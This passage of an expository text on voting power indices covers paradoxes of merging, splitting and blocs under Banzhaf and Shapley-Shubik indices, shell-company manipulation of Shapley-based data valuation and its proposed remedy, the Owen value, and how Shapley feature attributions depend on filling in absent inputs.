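The rule does not extend to three players, because merging the first two can change the value of the third. In [4; 2, 1, 1, 1], each small voter has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. If two of them merge, the game becomes [4; 2, 2, 1], and the merged voter has a value of 1/2, the sum of their earlier values. But the last small voter is now a dummy, so adding it to the bloc leaves the bloc's value at 1/2, although the three members had a total of 3/4 before merging.

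Under the Shapley-Shubik index, even a merged pair's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. In the opening example, the largest voter and one small voter had 0.548 between them before the merger and 0.533 after it. When a merged voter scores less than its parts did together, this is called the paradox of size. The merged voter still scores more than the largest voter did alone, which was 0.524. Felsenthal and Machover see nothing paradoxical in this, since people can sometimes achieve more by acting together and sometimes by acting separately.

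### Choosing whom to absorb

A second oddity appears when a voter can choose which of two others to take over. In [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the first voter has a normalised Banzhaf index of 8/28, or 0.286. It can take over either the other voter with 3 votes or the voter with 2.

| | New game | Banzhaf value | Normalised Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over 3 votes | [9; 6, 2, 1, 1, 1] | 8/16 | 8/20 = 0.400 | 0.50 |
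| Take over 2 votes | [9; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] | 7/16 | 7/17 = 0.412 | 0.45 |

Either purchase increases the first voter's power, but the normalised index gives the first voter a higher score for the smaller one. Aziz and colleagues named this the annexation non-monotonicity paradox. The smaller purchase gives the first voter fewer swings, but it also leaves each one-vote member with one swing instead of two, so the first voter has a larger share of the total. The Shapley-Shubik index always scores the purchase of the heavier voter at least as high. The Banzhaf value does too, by 2-efficiency, because a heavier voter never has a lower Banzhaf value than a lighter one.

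### When it pays to join a bloc

An absorbed voter has no further say, but voters who form a bloc by agreement all expect to benefit. If the score measures a share of a prize, the test is simple: the bloc's score has to exceed the sum of its members' scores, and the members can then divide the surplus. Felsenthal and Machover show that this test fails when the score measures influence, because members cannot pour out a probability like coffee from a jug. A member influences the final result only by influencing how the bloc votes. The bloc therefore needs an internal voting rule, and

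a member's influence through the bloc = its Banzhaf value under the internal rule × the bloc's Banzhaf value

Suppose that six voters have one vote each and need four to pass a proposal. Each has a Banzhaf value of 5/16. If three of them form a bloc, the bloc has a value of 14/16, less than its members' combined 15/16 before the merger. But if they decide the bloc's vote by majority, each member has a value of 1/2 inside the bloc and 7/16 overall, so all three gain. If they require unanimity instead, each has 7/32 overall, less than the original 5/16.

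A bloc of two can never benefit both members. By 2-efficiency, the bloc's value is the sum of the members' separate values, and an internal voting rule for two either gives each member half of that sum or gives one member all of it. A bloc of three can benefit all its members, because under majority rule each has an internal value of 1/2, and these add up to more than 1.

Conversely, in the game that opened this section, a bloc of the largest voter and two small ones has a Banzhaf value of 36/64, more than its members' combined 35/64. But every internal rule leaves at least one member with less influence than before. The largest voter can keep its 33/64 only as dictator of the bloc, which leaves the other two with no influence.

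Felsenthal and Machover applied this to a dispute about the EU's Council of Ministers, which then had 15 members. Critics of power indices had noticed that forming a bloc would reduce the combined normalised Banzhaf index of Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece from 0.322 to 0.247, and asked why the four countries would form one. But the bloc's Banzhaf value would be 0.356, and if three of its four members had to agree on a position, each would have an influence of 0.133. Italy, the strongest of the four, had 0.113 on its own. All four would therefore gain influence by forming the bloc, even though their combined normalised index would fall.

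### Splitting one voter into two

Splitting is the reverse of merging, and it matters most where an index determines payments and nobody can check identities, because one participant can then register under several names. Aziz and colleagues start with three voters who have two votes each, and divide the last voter into two voters with one vote each. The result depends on the quota. In the table, each score after the split is the total for the two new voters.

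| Before | After | Banzhaf value | Normalised Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [6; 2, 2, 2] | [6; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 1/4, unchanged | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| [5; 2, 2, 2] | [5; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 1/4, unchanged | 1/3 to 1/4 | 1/3 to 1/6 |
| [4; 2, 2, 2] | [4; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 1/2, unchanged | 1/3, unchanged | 1/3, unchanged |

With a quota of 6, every voter has a veto, so the split turns one veto into two, and each counts as much as anyone else's. With a quota of 5, all three original voters have a veto, but after the split the two large voters need only one of the two new voters. Only the large voters still have a veto.

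The same split can also raise one index and lower the other. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], if the first voter splits into two voters of weight 1, their combined normalised Banzhaf index is 1/3, up from 5/17, while their combined Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3, down from 2/5.

Aziz and colleagues worked out how much power a voter can gain or lose by splitting in two.

| | Largest possible gain | Largest possible loss |
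|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik index | A factor of 2n/(n + 1), which some games reach | A factor of (n + 1)/2, which some games reach |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | A factor of 2, which some games approach | At most a factor of n; the worst example they give loses a factor of roughly √(n/2π) |

Splitting can at most double a voter's Banzhaf share, because the two new voters together always have twice as many swings as the original and no other voter has fewer than before. The share can also fall sharply, because other voters may gain many swings. In the worst Banzhaf example, a dictator splits in half, and each half then needs either the other half or a large number of small voters to win. With 100 voters at the start, the former dictator's share falls from 1 to about 0.2.

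A voter can lose even more power by splitting into more than two. In [100; 99, 99], each voter has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/2. If one splits into 99 voters with one vote each, the remaining 99-vote voter is pivotal in every order except those where it comes first, so the 99 new voters have a combined index of only 1/100.

A voter who wants to gain therefore has to choose the split carefully. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a beneficial split exists, so no known method is fast in every case. For the Banzhaf index, they show this by converting a standard hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum, into a voting game. For each number in the list, they create a voter with eight times that many votes. They then add one voter with 2 votes and set the quota 2 votes above half of the other voters'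 total. The added voter has a swing only if some coalition of the others holds exactly half of their votes, which is possible only if the list can be divided into two equal sums. In that case, the voter gains by splitting its 2 votes. Otherwise, the voter and its parts are all dummies, so splitting gains it nothing.

This offers little protection in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 voters, who had about 200 votes each, and tried every way of dividing one voter in two. They found at least one profitable split in over 95.5 per cent of games under the Shapley-Shubik index and over 92.5 per cent under the normalised Banzhaf index. Most individual splits did harm, with fewer than 40 per cent profitable under Shapley-Shubik and fewer than 45 per cent under Banzhaf. A voter who splits at random will therefore probably lose power, but one who searches for a profitable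 split will usually find one. The exact figures may not carry over to real councils, because the quotas were drawn from between zero and the total vote, so a minority of the votes could win in about half of the games.

Other voters can respond by splitting too. Aziz and Paterson (2009) point out in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* that under unanimity every voter has the same reason to split. If all three voters in [6; 2, 2, 2] split in two, each pair has a combined score of 1/3, the same as the original voter had.

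### Data owners with several names

Data markets that pay suppliers by Shapley value usually treat each supplier, with all its records, as one player. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a supplier can often raise its total payment by dividing its records among several subsidiaries, and calls this a shell company attack.

Whether it works depends on the learning curve. Suppose that all records come from the same source, so that only their number matters on average, and let U(s) be the expected accuracy with s records. Lee and colleagues prove that dividing pays on average if, for every s,

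U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

On a curve with diminishing returns, this means each record adds less than the one before, but the drop gets smaller each time. Gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 points fit the condition, but gains of 8, 7, 5 and 2 do not. Economists call the condition prudence. It is plausible for machine learning, where performance often improves quickly at first and then levels off.

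The reason is easiest to see with two suppliers. Say that one has c records and the other divides its own into lots of a and b. The overlap between the two lots is the amount by which their separate contributions exceed their joint contribution, when x records from elsewhere are already present:

overlap(x) = U(x + a) + U(x + b) − U(x) − U(x + a + b)

Lee and colleagues' general formula then reduces to

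gain from dividing = [overlap(0) − overlap(c)] / 6

Dividing therefore raises a supplier's total score if its lots overlap more in what they add to accuracy without the other supplier's data than with it. For example, suppose accuracy is 50 per cent without data and 80, 90, 94 and 96 per cent with 50, 100, 150 and 200 records. Each supplier has 100 records, and the second divides its records into two lots of 50. The lots overlap by 20 points without the first supplier's data and by 2 points with it, so dividing raises the second supplier's total score by 3 points. The table compares this with other ways of scoring the same suppliers, all in percentage points except for the shares.

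| Method | Dividing supplier, before | After, both lots | Other supplier, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, suppliers as players | 23 | 26 | 23 | 20 |
| Banzhaf value, suppliers as players | 23 | 23 | 23 | 18.5 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 50% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Sum of the records' own Shapley values | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The same formula explains the voting examples, because a vote is a learning curve with a single step. Suppose the model works only with all 200 records. The overlap is then 0 without the other supplier and −1 with it, and dividing raises the supplier's Shapley value from 1/2 to 2/3. If 150 records are enough, the overlap with the other supplier present is 1, and dividing lowers the value from 1/2 to 1/3. The attack can therefore lower the attacker's score when a model learns a task suddenly at some threshold.

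A supplier can't raise its total Banzhaf value by splitting into two lots, because 2-efficiency means the two lots' values add up to the original value. If the curve meets Lee and colleagues' condition, splitting into three or more lots lowers the supplier's total. This follows from the formulas, not from their paper. This protection against splitting is lost if the buyer divides a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, because splitting also lowers the other supplier's Banzhaf value.

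Lee and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a simple classifier that separated two clusters of points. They gave two groups 100 training samples each and divided the second group into two, three and then four parts. The first group's Shapley value fell as the second group split, although the data stayed the same. They report the same trend for other random seeds but give no confidence intervals.

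A second experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after further training on 30 logos from each of four brands. Google's and Sprite's images were each split into groups of 20 and 10. This raised both brands' shares of the credit for generated logos so much that they received more credit than Vodafone for images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

### Scoring the records instead of the owners

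Lee and colleagues propose calculating the Shapley value of every individual record and paying each owner the sum of its records' values. They call this the Faithful Group Shapley Value. Splitting a company cannot change the total paid for its records, because the players are the records, which the split doesn't change.

They also prove that no other method satisfies five axioms together. Four are versions of the Shapley value's own axioms for groups. The fifth, faithfulness, requires that a group's score does not depend on how the remaining records are grouped. The proof takes three steps:

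1. If every record is its own group, the first four axioms are the ordinary Shapley axioms, so each record must get its Shapley value.
2. Now combine some records into one group and leave the rest single. By faithfulness, the single records keep their scores. By efficiency, the group gets what remains of the total, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values.
3. Regrouping the other records cannot change this score, again by faithfulness.

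Adding up the records' Banzhaf values would be just as safe from shell companies, but it would violate efficiency.

The remedy takes a lot of computation because there are far more records than owners. With five owners, a buyer can calculate exact scores by training a model on each of the 32 coalitions, but with thousands of records the buyer can only estimate them. If an owner holds a fixed fraction of n records, estimating each record's value separately and adding the results takes a number of training runs that grows roughly with n². Lee and colleagues developed an algorithm that reduces this to roughly n, apart from logarithmic factors and under some assumptions about how stable the model is.

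The algorithm relies on most large random coalitions containing an owner's records in about the same proportion as the full dataset. For these coalitions, it compares a model given one more of the owner's records with a model given one more of somebody else's. On an artificial game with known answers and up to 256 players, it was more accurate than seven existing methods with the same budget.

Even so, the algorithm works through every coalition size and needs at least two training runs for nearly all of them. For a dataset of a million records, that means about two million runs. In the logo experiment, one sample took nearly 30 hours, so Lee and colleagues used only two samples per estimate. For coalitions too small to train a meaningful model, they suggest adding uninformative data, such as real examples with shuffled labels.

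The guarantee also depends on a fixed list of records, and the theorem does not cover an owner who changes that list by cutting a long document in two. Suppose that each supplier in the earlier example has a single document, equivalent to 100 of the old records, and that one supplier cuts its document in half. The records' own Shapley values are now the ones in the first row of the table, and the supplier's total rises from 23 to 26. A buyer could prevent this by setting the unit itself, such as a passage of 500 words, but smaller units mean more players and more computation.

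Copying also defeats the remedy. If one supplier copies another's valuable record, symmetry gives the two copies equal Shapley values, so the copier gets half the credit for work it did not do. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, and describe defending against both attacks for general value functions as an open problem. The section "What do the indices do with redundant copies?" discusses copying further.

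### Who decides the groups?

The choice of groups can change scores even when nobody is trying to cheat. Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict the progression of diabetes and grouped the patients in seven ways, using different combinations of sex, age and body mass index. When they added up the Shapley values of all groups in each age band, each of the three bands came first under at least one grouping. The youngest band always came first when they added up individual patients' values instead. That ranking stays the same almost by definition, since the sum covers the same patients each time, but the group results show that a claim about which patients matter most can depend on an arbitrary choice of groups.

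Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the groups changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. They also note that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually.

The Owen value is a two-stage Shapley value that keeps the players separate but takes account of their groups. The groups join in random order, and the members of each group join consecutively, also in random order. A player's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over these orders. Because members join consecutively, their contributions add up to what their group would add as a single player.

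In the example with two suppliers, an evaluator who knows that the two lots of 50 records belong together can use the Owen value. Each lot gets 11.5 points and the other supplier gets 23, as if the lots had never been split. The ordinary Shapley value gives each lot 13 points. The Owen value is therefore an easy defence against shell companies, but only if the evaluator can find out who owns them. If the owner conceals the link, the evaluator treats the lots as separate groups, and the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

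Features present a similar choice, because a data scientist often stores one piece of information in several columns. Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant's income and address both pass a check. If income and address are the two players, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the address is split into a city column and a street column, and both have to pass, each of the three columns gets 1/3. The address now has 2/3 of the credit, although the model makes the same decisions. Treating the two address columns as one group in the Owen value restores the even split between income and address.

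## Do the paradoxes show that an index is wrong?

A voter's normalised Banzhaf index can rise when the voter gives votes away and fall when the voter absorbs another. Voting theorists disagree about whether such results discredit an index or reveal something unexpected about power.

In 1995, Felsenthal and Machover argued that most of the known paradoxes were paradoxical only in a weak sense, but that three were crippling. Two of these, the donation and bloc paradoxes, were new. The third was the older paradox of weighted voting, in which a voter scores lower than a voter with less weight in the same game. Of the four indices they compared, only the Shapley-Shubik index avoids all three. Fara and Miller recall in *In Memoriam*, their obituary of Felsenthal, that he and Machover concluded it was the only reasonable index.

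Three years later, they and William Zwicker found a test that the Shapley-Shubik index fails. When proposals need the approval of two chambers, a member who has more power than another member of the same chamber should also have more power in the combined system. The Banzhaf value always passes this test, but the Shapley-Shubik index can reverse the ranking.

A related test adds a single voter with a veto and otherwise leaves the rule unchanged. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A needs the support of B or C. After the change, A also needs the newcomer's support.

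| Score | A and B before | Ratio | A and B after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3 | 3/8 and 1/8 | 3 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 2/3 and 1/6 | 4 | 5/12 and 1/12 | 5 |

The Banzhaf values halve because the newcomer blocks half of all proposals, which affects A and B equally. Felsenthal and Machover saw no reason for the newcomer to help A relative to B, as it does under the Shapley-Shubik index. Because each classic index failed some plausible test, they began to suspect that "power" meant two different things.

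### Influence and prizes

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) distinguish I-power, which is influence over the outcome, from P-power, which is an expected share of a prize. With I-power, voters simply support the proposals they like, and the result affects everyone, so it makes sense even with a secret ballot. P-power requires bargaining and binding agreements, so the vote must be open.

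Moving a committee from majority rule to unanimity reduces each member's influence but not their share of a prize (their P-power). Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, adds that the rules don't determine the size of the prize, so it makes no sense to ask which rule gives a voter more P-power in absolute terms.

Machover holds that no acceptable measure of power in either sense may rank a lighter voter above a heavier one or suffer from the donation or bloc paradox. The Banzhaf value meets all three requirements, so they need not rule out Banzhaf's approach. Only the normalised index fails, and Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, warn against using it to compare two voting rules. Measuring the effect of a donation or merger requires such a comparison. For example, Ireland's normalised index rose when Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986,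 even though its Banzhaf value fell, because most other members' values fell more.

Other requirements apply to only one sense of power. Felsenthal and Machover proposed that a voter with a veto should have at least 1/k of the total power, where k is the size of the smallest winning coalition. The normalised Banzhaf index violates this requirement in the earlier game [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1]. A has a veto and can win with B alone, so its share should be at least 1/2. The Banzhaf index gives it only 9/19, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives it 0.55.

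Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, explain why this requirement concerns a prize. Suppose an outsider wants to bribe just enough voters to pass a proposal. The cheapest plan is to buy A and B. C, D and E could take B's place, but nobody could take A's, so A should be able to demand at least half the money. We can't infer from this how often A's vote changes a result.

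Machover concedes that the prize interpretation has its own weakness, because nobody has a convincing general theory of how three or more players bargain. The case for the Shapley-Shubik index therefore depends on the appeal of Shapley's axioms. Montero (2014), in *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting*, found that the equilibrium of a widely used bargaining model by David Baron and John Ferejohn violates several requirements that Felsenthal and Machover consider essential. For instance, a voter can do worse than another voter whom it could replace in any winning coalition. If the model describes real bargaining, these requirements are too strict for P-power.

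### Can a lighter voter have more power?

Local monotonicity requires that a heavier voter never score below a lighter one. Holler and Napel argue that power meets this requirement in some situations but not in others, so an index should be able to show when it doesn't. Their example is the earlier game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], where both the Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices rank the voters with 15 votes above the voter with 20.

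| Votes | Swings | Swings in minimal winning coalitions | Holler-Packel index | Deegan-Packel index | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 11 | 4 | 4/15 | 0.300 | 11/16 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 2/15 | 0.150 | 5/16 |
| 15 (each of three) | 3 | 3 | 3/15 | 0.183 | 3/16 |

The voter with 20 votes has more swings than a voter with 15, but three of those swings occur in coalitions that also contain the largest voter and one small voter. The small voter is surplus there, because 35 and 20 votes are already enough to win. The Holler-Packel index ignores such coalitions. Its rationale is that winning produces a public good, which everyone can enjoy without using it up, so a surplus member has no need to contribute. If a coalition with surplus members forms anyway, Holler and Napel attribute this to luck or shared preferences rather than power.

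Machover finds this story incoherent. If enjoying the good takes nothing from anyone, the members have no reason to bargain or to keep anyone out. He adds that a coalition with a surplus member may contain more than one minimal coalition. If the first three voters in [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] form a coalition, the first could have won with either of the other two, and the theory does not settle which of those two deserves the credit. *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* (Braham and Steffen, 2002) repeats a harsher comparison from the political theorist Brian Barry. If a thermometer doesn't register a higher temperature in a flame, we learn that the thermometer is broken, not something new about heat.

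Holler and Napel have better examples. If parties have positions on a political map and proposals vary at random, a party in the middle is pivotal more often than an equally large party at the edge, and may be pivotal more often than a somewhat larger one. An index that takes positions into account, such as the Owen-Shapley spatial index, should rank the smaller party higher. Dividing voters into groups can also cause a voter with more votes to rank lower. In the early 2000s, the International Monetary Fund's 184 members shared 24 seats on its executive board. Several ways of combining a country's power within its group with the group's power on the board produced rankings that did not follow the countries' votes.

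In these cases, the lighter voter has an advantage that the list of weights leaves out. Braham and Steffen suspect that power rises with a voter's resources, provided that "resources" includes such advantages as well as votes. This supports Holler and Napel's general point but gives little support to the Holler-Packel index. In the example above, the voter with 20 votes could replace a voter with 15 in any winning coalition and the coalition would still win. The voter with 20 votes scores lower solely because the index does not count some of its swings, so the lower score is only as credible as the public-good story.

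### Behaviour as a second input

Laruelle and Valenciano make the missing information explicit in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* (2005). Their model takes two inputs, the voting rule and the probability of each possible combination of yes and no votes, and they use it to define two measures.

- Success is the probability that the outcome matches the voter's own vote.
- Decisiveness is the probability that the outcome matches the voter's vote and would have been different if that voter alone had voted the other way.

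If every combination of votes is equally likely, a voter's probability of being decisive is its Banzhaf value. If instead every number of yes votes, from none to all, is equally likely, and the voters who cast them are chosen at random, that probability is the Shapley-Shubik index. The Deegan-Packel, Holler-Packel and Johnston indices are not probabilities of being decisive under any pattern of behaviour.

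Laruelle and Valenciano use this model to test the dominance postulate, which extends local monotonicity to rules without weights. If one voter can replace another in any winning coalition without making it lose, the first should score at least as high as the second. For example, a parliament might have one large right-wing party and three small left-wing parties, and use the rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. The large party can win with any small one, and the three small parties can win together. If everyone votes by coin toss, the large party has a decisiveness of 3/4 and each small party 1/4.

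Now suppose the small parties always vote together against the large one. Half the time they vote yes and win, and the other half they vote no and the large party's proposal fails. Each small party is always successful. Each is also always decisive, because the large party would win if any one of them changed its vote. The large party scores zero on both measures, so the dominance postulate fails, but this is unsurprising given how the parties vote.

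The postulate always holds if the probability of a combination depends only on how many voters say yes, so it cannot help anyone choose between the Banzhaf value, the Shapley-Shubik index and other semivalues. The donation and bloc postulates are even less selective, since decisiveness satisfies them for any fixed pattern of behaviour. Success also satisfies them, and it doesn't measure influence, because a dummy voter succeeds half the time when everyone tosses a coin. Laruelle and Valenciano think that only the two-chamber postulate, of those they tested, has some power to discriminate. Decisiveness satisfies it whenever the two chambers vote independently, which they do not do under the voting pattern behind the Shapley-Shubik index.

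They conclude that testing indices before specifying what they should measure is "a very dubious (not to say metaphysical) methodology". Felsenthal and Machover's later work is closer to this view than their 1995 paper is, since it also starts by asking what power means. The postulates still have some use for catching mistakes, since they expose the problem with normalising Banzhaf values.

Success and decisiveness can also move in opposite directions. In another of Laruelle and Valenciano's examples, three voters decide by majority and the second starts to copy the first. The first voter's success rises from 7/8 to 1, but its decisiveness falls from 3/4 to 1/4. The first voter now wins every vote, but no single vote is decisive when the third voter agrees.

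### Vetoes and partial credit

Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, and Adrian Vetta, a mathematician, think that a voter can help to bring about a result without being decisive. Their Recursive Measure gives partial credit in such cases. For each possible combination of votes, it scores a voter as follows:

1. If the voter is on the losing side, the score is 0.
2. If the voter is decisive, the score is 1.
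3. Otherwise, consider every way in which one member of the winning side could switch sides without changing the outcome. Work out the voter's score after each switch, using these same rules, and take the average.

The voter's power is the average score over all combinations of votes, each counted equally. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, also interpret the score using a random walk. Members of the winning side defect one at a time at random, as long as the outcome stays the same, and the score is the probability that the voter becomes decisive before defecting.

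Suppose three voters decide by majority rule and all vote yes. A given voter becomes decisive and scores 1 if either of the others switches, but is on the losing side and scores 0 if it switches itself. Its average score over the three possible switches is 2/3. Across all eight combinations of votes, the voter scores 1 in the four where it is decisive, 2/3 in the two unanimous ones and 0 in the two where it is on the losing side. Its power is therefore (4 + 4/3) / 8 = 2/3, compared with a Banzhaf value of 1/2.

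Abizadeh and Vetta tested the three measures against five postulates about blockers, voters who can stop a decision on their own. The postulates also have counterparts for voters who can force a proposal through. In the table, k is the number of voters in a winning coalition.

| Postulate | Banzhaf value | Shapley-Shubik index | Recursive Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc made up only of blockers has no more power than its members had in total | Fails | Meets | Meets |
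| The same holds for any bloc that contains a blocker | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| If all k members of a winning coalition are blockers, each has at least 1/k of a dictator's power | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| A blocker has at least 1/k of a dictator's power even if other members of the coalition are not blockers | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Adding a blocker leaves the ratios between the other voters' scores unchanged | Meets | Fails | Meets, if yes and no votes are scored separately |

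A three-member committee that decides unanimously shows all four of the Banzhaf value's failures. Each member has a value of 1/4, which is less than the required 1/3. As a bloc, the three become a dictator with a value of 1, although separately their values total only 3/4. Under the Recursive Measure, each member has 5/12, which satisfies all four postulates. The Shapley-Shubik index fails the second postulate in [3; 2, 1, 1], where A and B have 5/6 between them but would be a dictator with a score of 1 as a bloc.

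A defender of the Banzhaf value can reject the postulates about blocs. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Banzhaf values are probabilities of overlapping events, since several voters can be decisive at once, so their sum is not the probability of any particular event. A defender can also dispute the 1/k postulates. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that k blockers who form a winning coalition can act together as a dictator, so each should have at least 1/k of a dictator's power. But dividing a group's power among its members is much more natural for a prize than for influence. If seven voters need unanimity, one member's vote changes the result only when the other six all vote yes, which happens in 1/64 of cases, and it is not obvious why a measure of influence should give that member at least 1/7.

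The Recursive Measure passes the last test only because Abizadeh and Vetta changed the test. Felsenthal and Machover's original version compares total scores. When a blocker joins [3; 2, 1, 1], the ratio of A's Recursive Measure to B's rises from 2.35 to 2.58, so the measure fails that version. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that a new veto limits what the others can achieve by voting yes, and that voters differ in how much of their power comes from yes votes. If only yes votes count, the ratio stays at 2. This defence is reasonable, but changing the test weakens the claim that the new measure does better on tests that were independent of it.

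The measure has a political purpose too. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* (The Journal of Politics), Abizadeh argues that members of permanent minorities have less voting power than others even when all votes have equal weight, because there is "power in numbers". The argument uses a version of the measure based on how people actually vote. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) object that this version doesn't support Abizadeh's conclusion. Suppose 2,000,001 people always outvote 1,000,000 others. A member of the majority gets partial credit for voting with the winning side, but a member of the minority could have voted with that side too and received almost the same credit. The two members therefore have almost equal power if power depends on what each could do while everyone else's vote stays the same.

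To find a large difference, one has to assume that if a member of the majority had voted differently, the rest would have too, because the same social causes influence them all. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to a man who prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

They also construct a case in which the measure favours the minority. In a group of five, voter 1 always disagrees with voters 4 and 5. Voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 a quarter of the time and with voters 4 and 5 the rest of the time, so voter 1 is usually outvoted. The table shows the average credit each voter would get for voting as they prefer or for switching, while the others vote as before.

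| | Voting as they prefer | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Voter 5 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Voter 5 would get more credit for voting as they prefer, but Ingham and Kolodny compare the credit for yes votes and no votes separately. If voter 1 favours a proposal, voter 5 opposes it. A yes vote would then earn 0.25 for voter 1 and 0.19 for voter 5, and a no vote would earn 0.70 for voter 1 and 0.56 for voter 5. By this comparison, voter 1 has more power despite usually losing. The objection applies to Abizadeh's claim about minorities, not to the version of the measure that treats all combinations of votes as equally likely.

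### Two uses in AI

Power can mean a share of a prize or influence over an outcome. Applying this distinction to AI is an inference from the voting literature, not an established result. On this reading, deciding how much to pay each data owner is a matter of dividing a prize, while finding which part of a model drives its behaviour is a question about influence.

The paradox of size makes an index unsuitable for setting payments if owners can profit by splitting up under several names, but it is harmless when the index measures influence. If a group of neurons scores less as one player than its members did separately, nobody profits, and the difference shows only that the score depends on how the researcher chose the players.

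The requirement that a blocker gets at least 1/k matters for payments in the same way. Suppose a model works only if it has one particular dataset and at least one of several others. The owner of the essential dataset can reasonably demand at least half the revenue, since two datasets are enough and the second is replaceable. A researcher who wants to know how often removing a dataset would break the model has no reason to impose that minimum.

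Laruelle and Valenciano's second input also has a counterpart in AI. Neurons and training examples do not vote, so the probabilities of coalitions usually reflect the researcher's choice of what to remove together. The dominance postulate is still useful. If replacing one component with another never lowers the value of any coalition, every semivalue scores the replacement at least as high, even in a game that is not monotone. An index that fails this test needs a special justification, as the Holler-Packel index does in voting.

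The effect of adding a blocker could mislead someone who studies influence. Suppose a system answers correctly when part A works with part B or part C, and the developer adds a filter that has to approve every answer. If no answer gets through without the filter, this is the veto example from the start of this section. The ratio of A's Shapley value to B's rises from 4 to 5, although the filter has not changed how A and B work together. The ratio of their Banzhaf values stays at 3. A researcher who relies on the Shapley ratio would wrongly conclude that A has become more important relative to B. The change in that ratio may be acceptable if separate companies own the parts and divide the revenue, because the filter's owner is a new party to the bargain and the others have no fixed claim to their old proportions.

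## Does a score of zero mean that a component does nothing?

An engineer might simplify a model by removing every component that scores zero. In a vote, this would be safe under the Banzhaf and Shapley values, because the only players who score zero are dummies, who never change the result by joining a coalition. Voting games are monotone, so no player's marginal contribution to a coalition is negative. Both values average these contributions with a positive weight on every coalition, so the average is zero if and only if every contribution is zero.

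The leave-one-out score has no such guarantee even in a vote, as the zeros for B and C in [3; 2, 1, 1] showed.

In AI, a part that affects every result can have a Banzhaf or Shapley value of exactly zero, and an input that the model never uses can have a value above zero.

### Credit for an input that the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how an input that a model doesn't use can get credit. In its example, the model has two inputs and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal.

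Suppose both inputs are 1 and we want to explain the output, which is also 1. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are present, so the evaluator has to fill in the absent ones. It can draw their values either from data points where the present features have the same values, or independently of the present features.

| | Filled in from correlation | Filled in independently |
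|---|---|---|
| Value with no features present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value with x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| Value with x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 1/4 | 0 |

The scores in each column add up to 1/2, the difference between this output and the average output. Filling in missing inputs from their correlation with the known ones assigns half of that total to an input that the model ignores. The Banzhaf values are the same as these Shapley values, as they always are with two players.

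The dummy axiom holds in both columns, because it applies to the value function v and not to the model f. When the evaluator uses the correlation, it can infer x₁ from x₂. Adding x₂ to the empty coalition raises the value from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ is not a dummy. Drawing x₁ and x₂ independently creates a different game, in which x₂ is a dummy and scores zero.

### Which way of filling in is right?

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue against using correlation to assign scores. In a fairness audit, for example, an attribute may get a large score even if the model obeys a rule not to use it. They also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements on each of 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the other seven also got non-zero scores.

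Rare values also cause problems if the evaluator fills in absent values only from training examples that match the known ones exactly. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever measurement joins first then gets all the credit, so all ten score equally whatever the model does. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how similar they should be. Their own method, Baseline Shapley, takes the absent values from a fixed reference input. A feature that the model ignores then always scores zero, but the other scores depend on the choice of reference.

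Janzing and colleagues defend independent draws with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. Setting x₂ by hand does not change x₁, so the usual link between them should not affect the score.

Janzing and colleagues applied this argument to SHAP, the explanation method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. SHAP's definition took correlations between inputs into account, but that version is hard to compute, so SHAP drew the inputs independently as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they warned others not to "improve" SHAP by estimating the correlations better.

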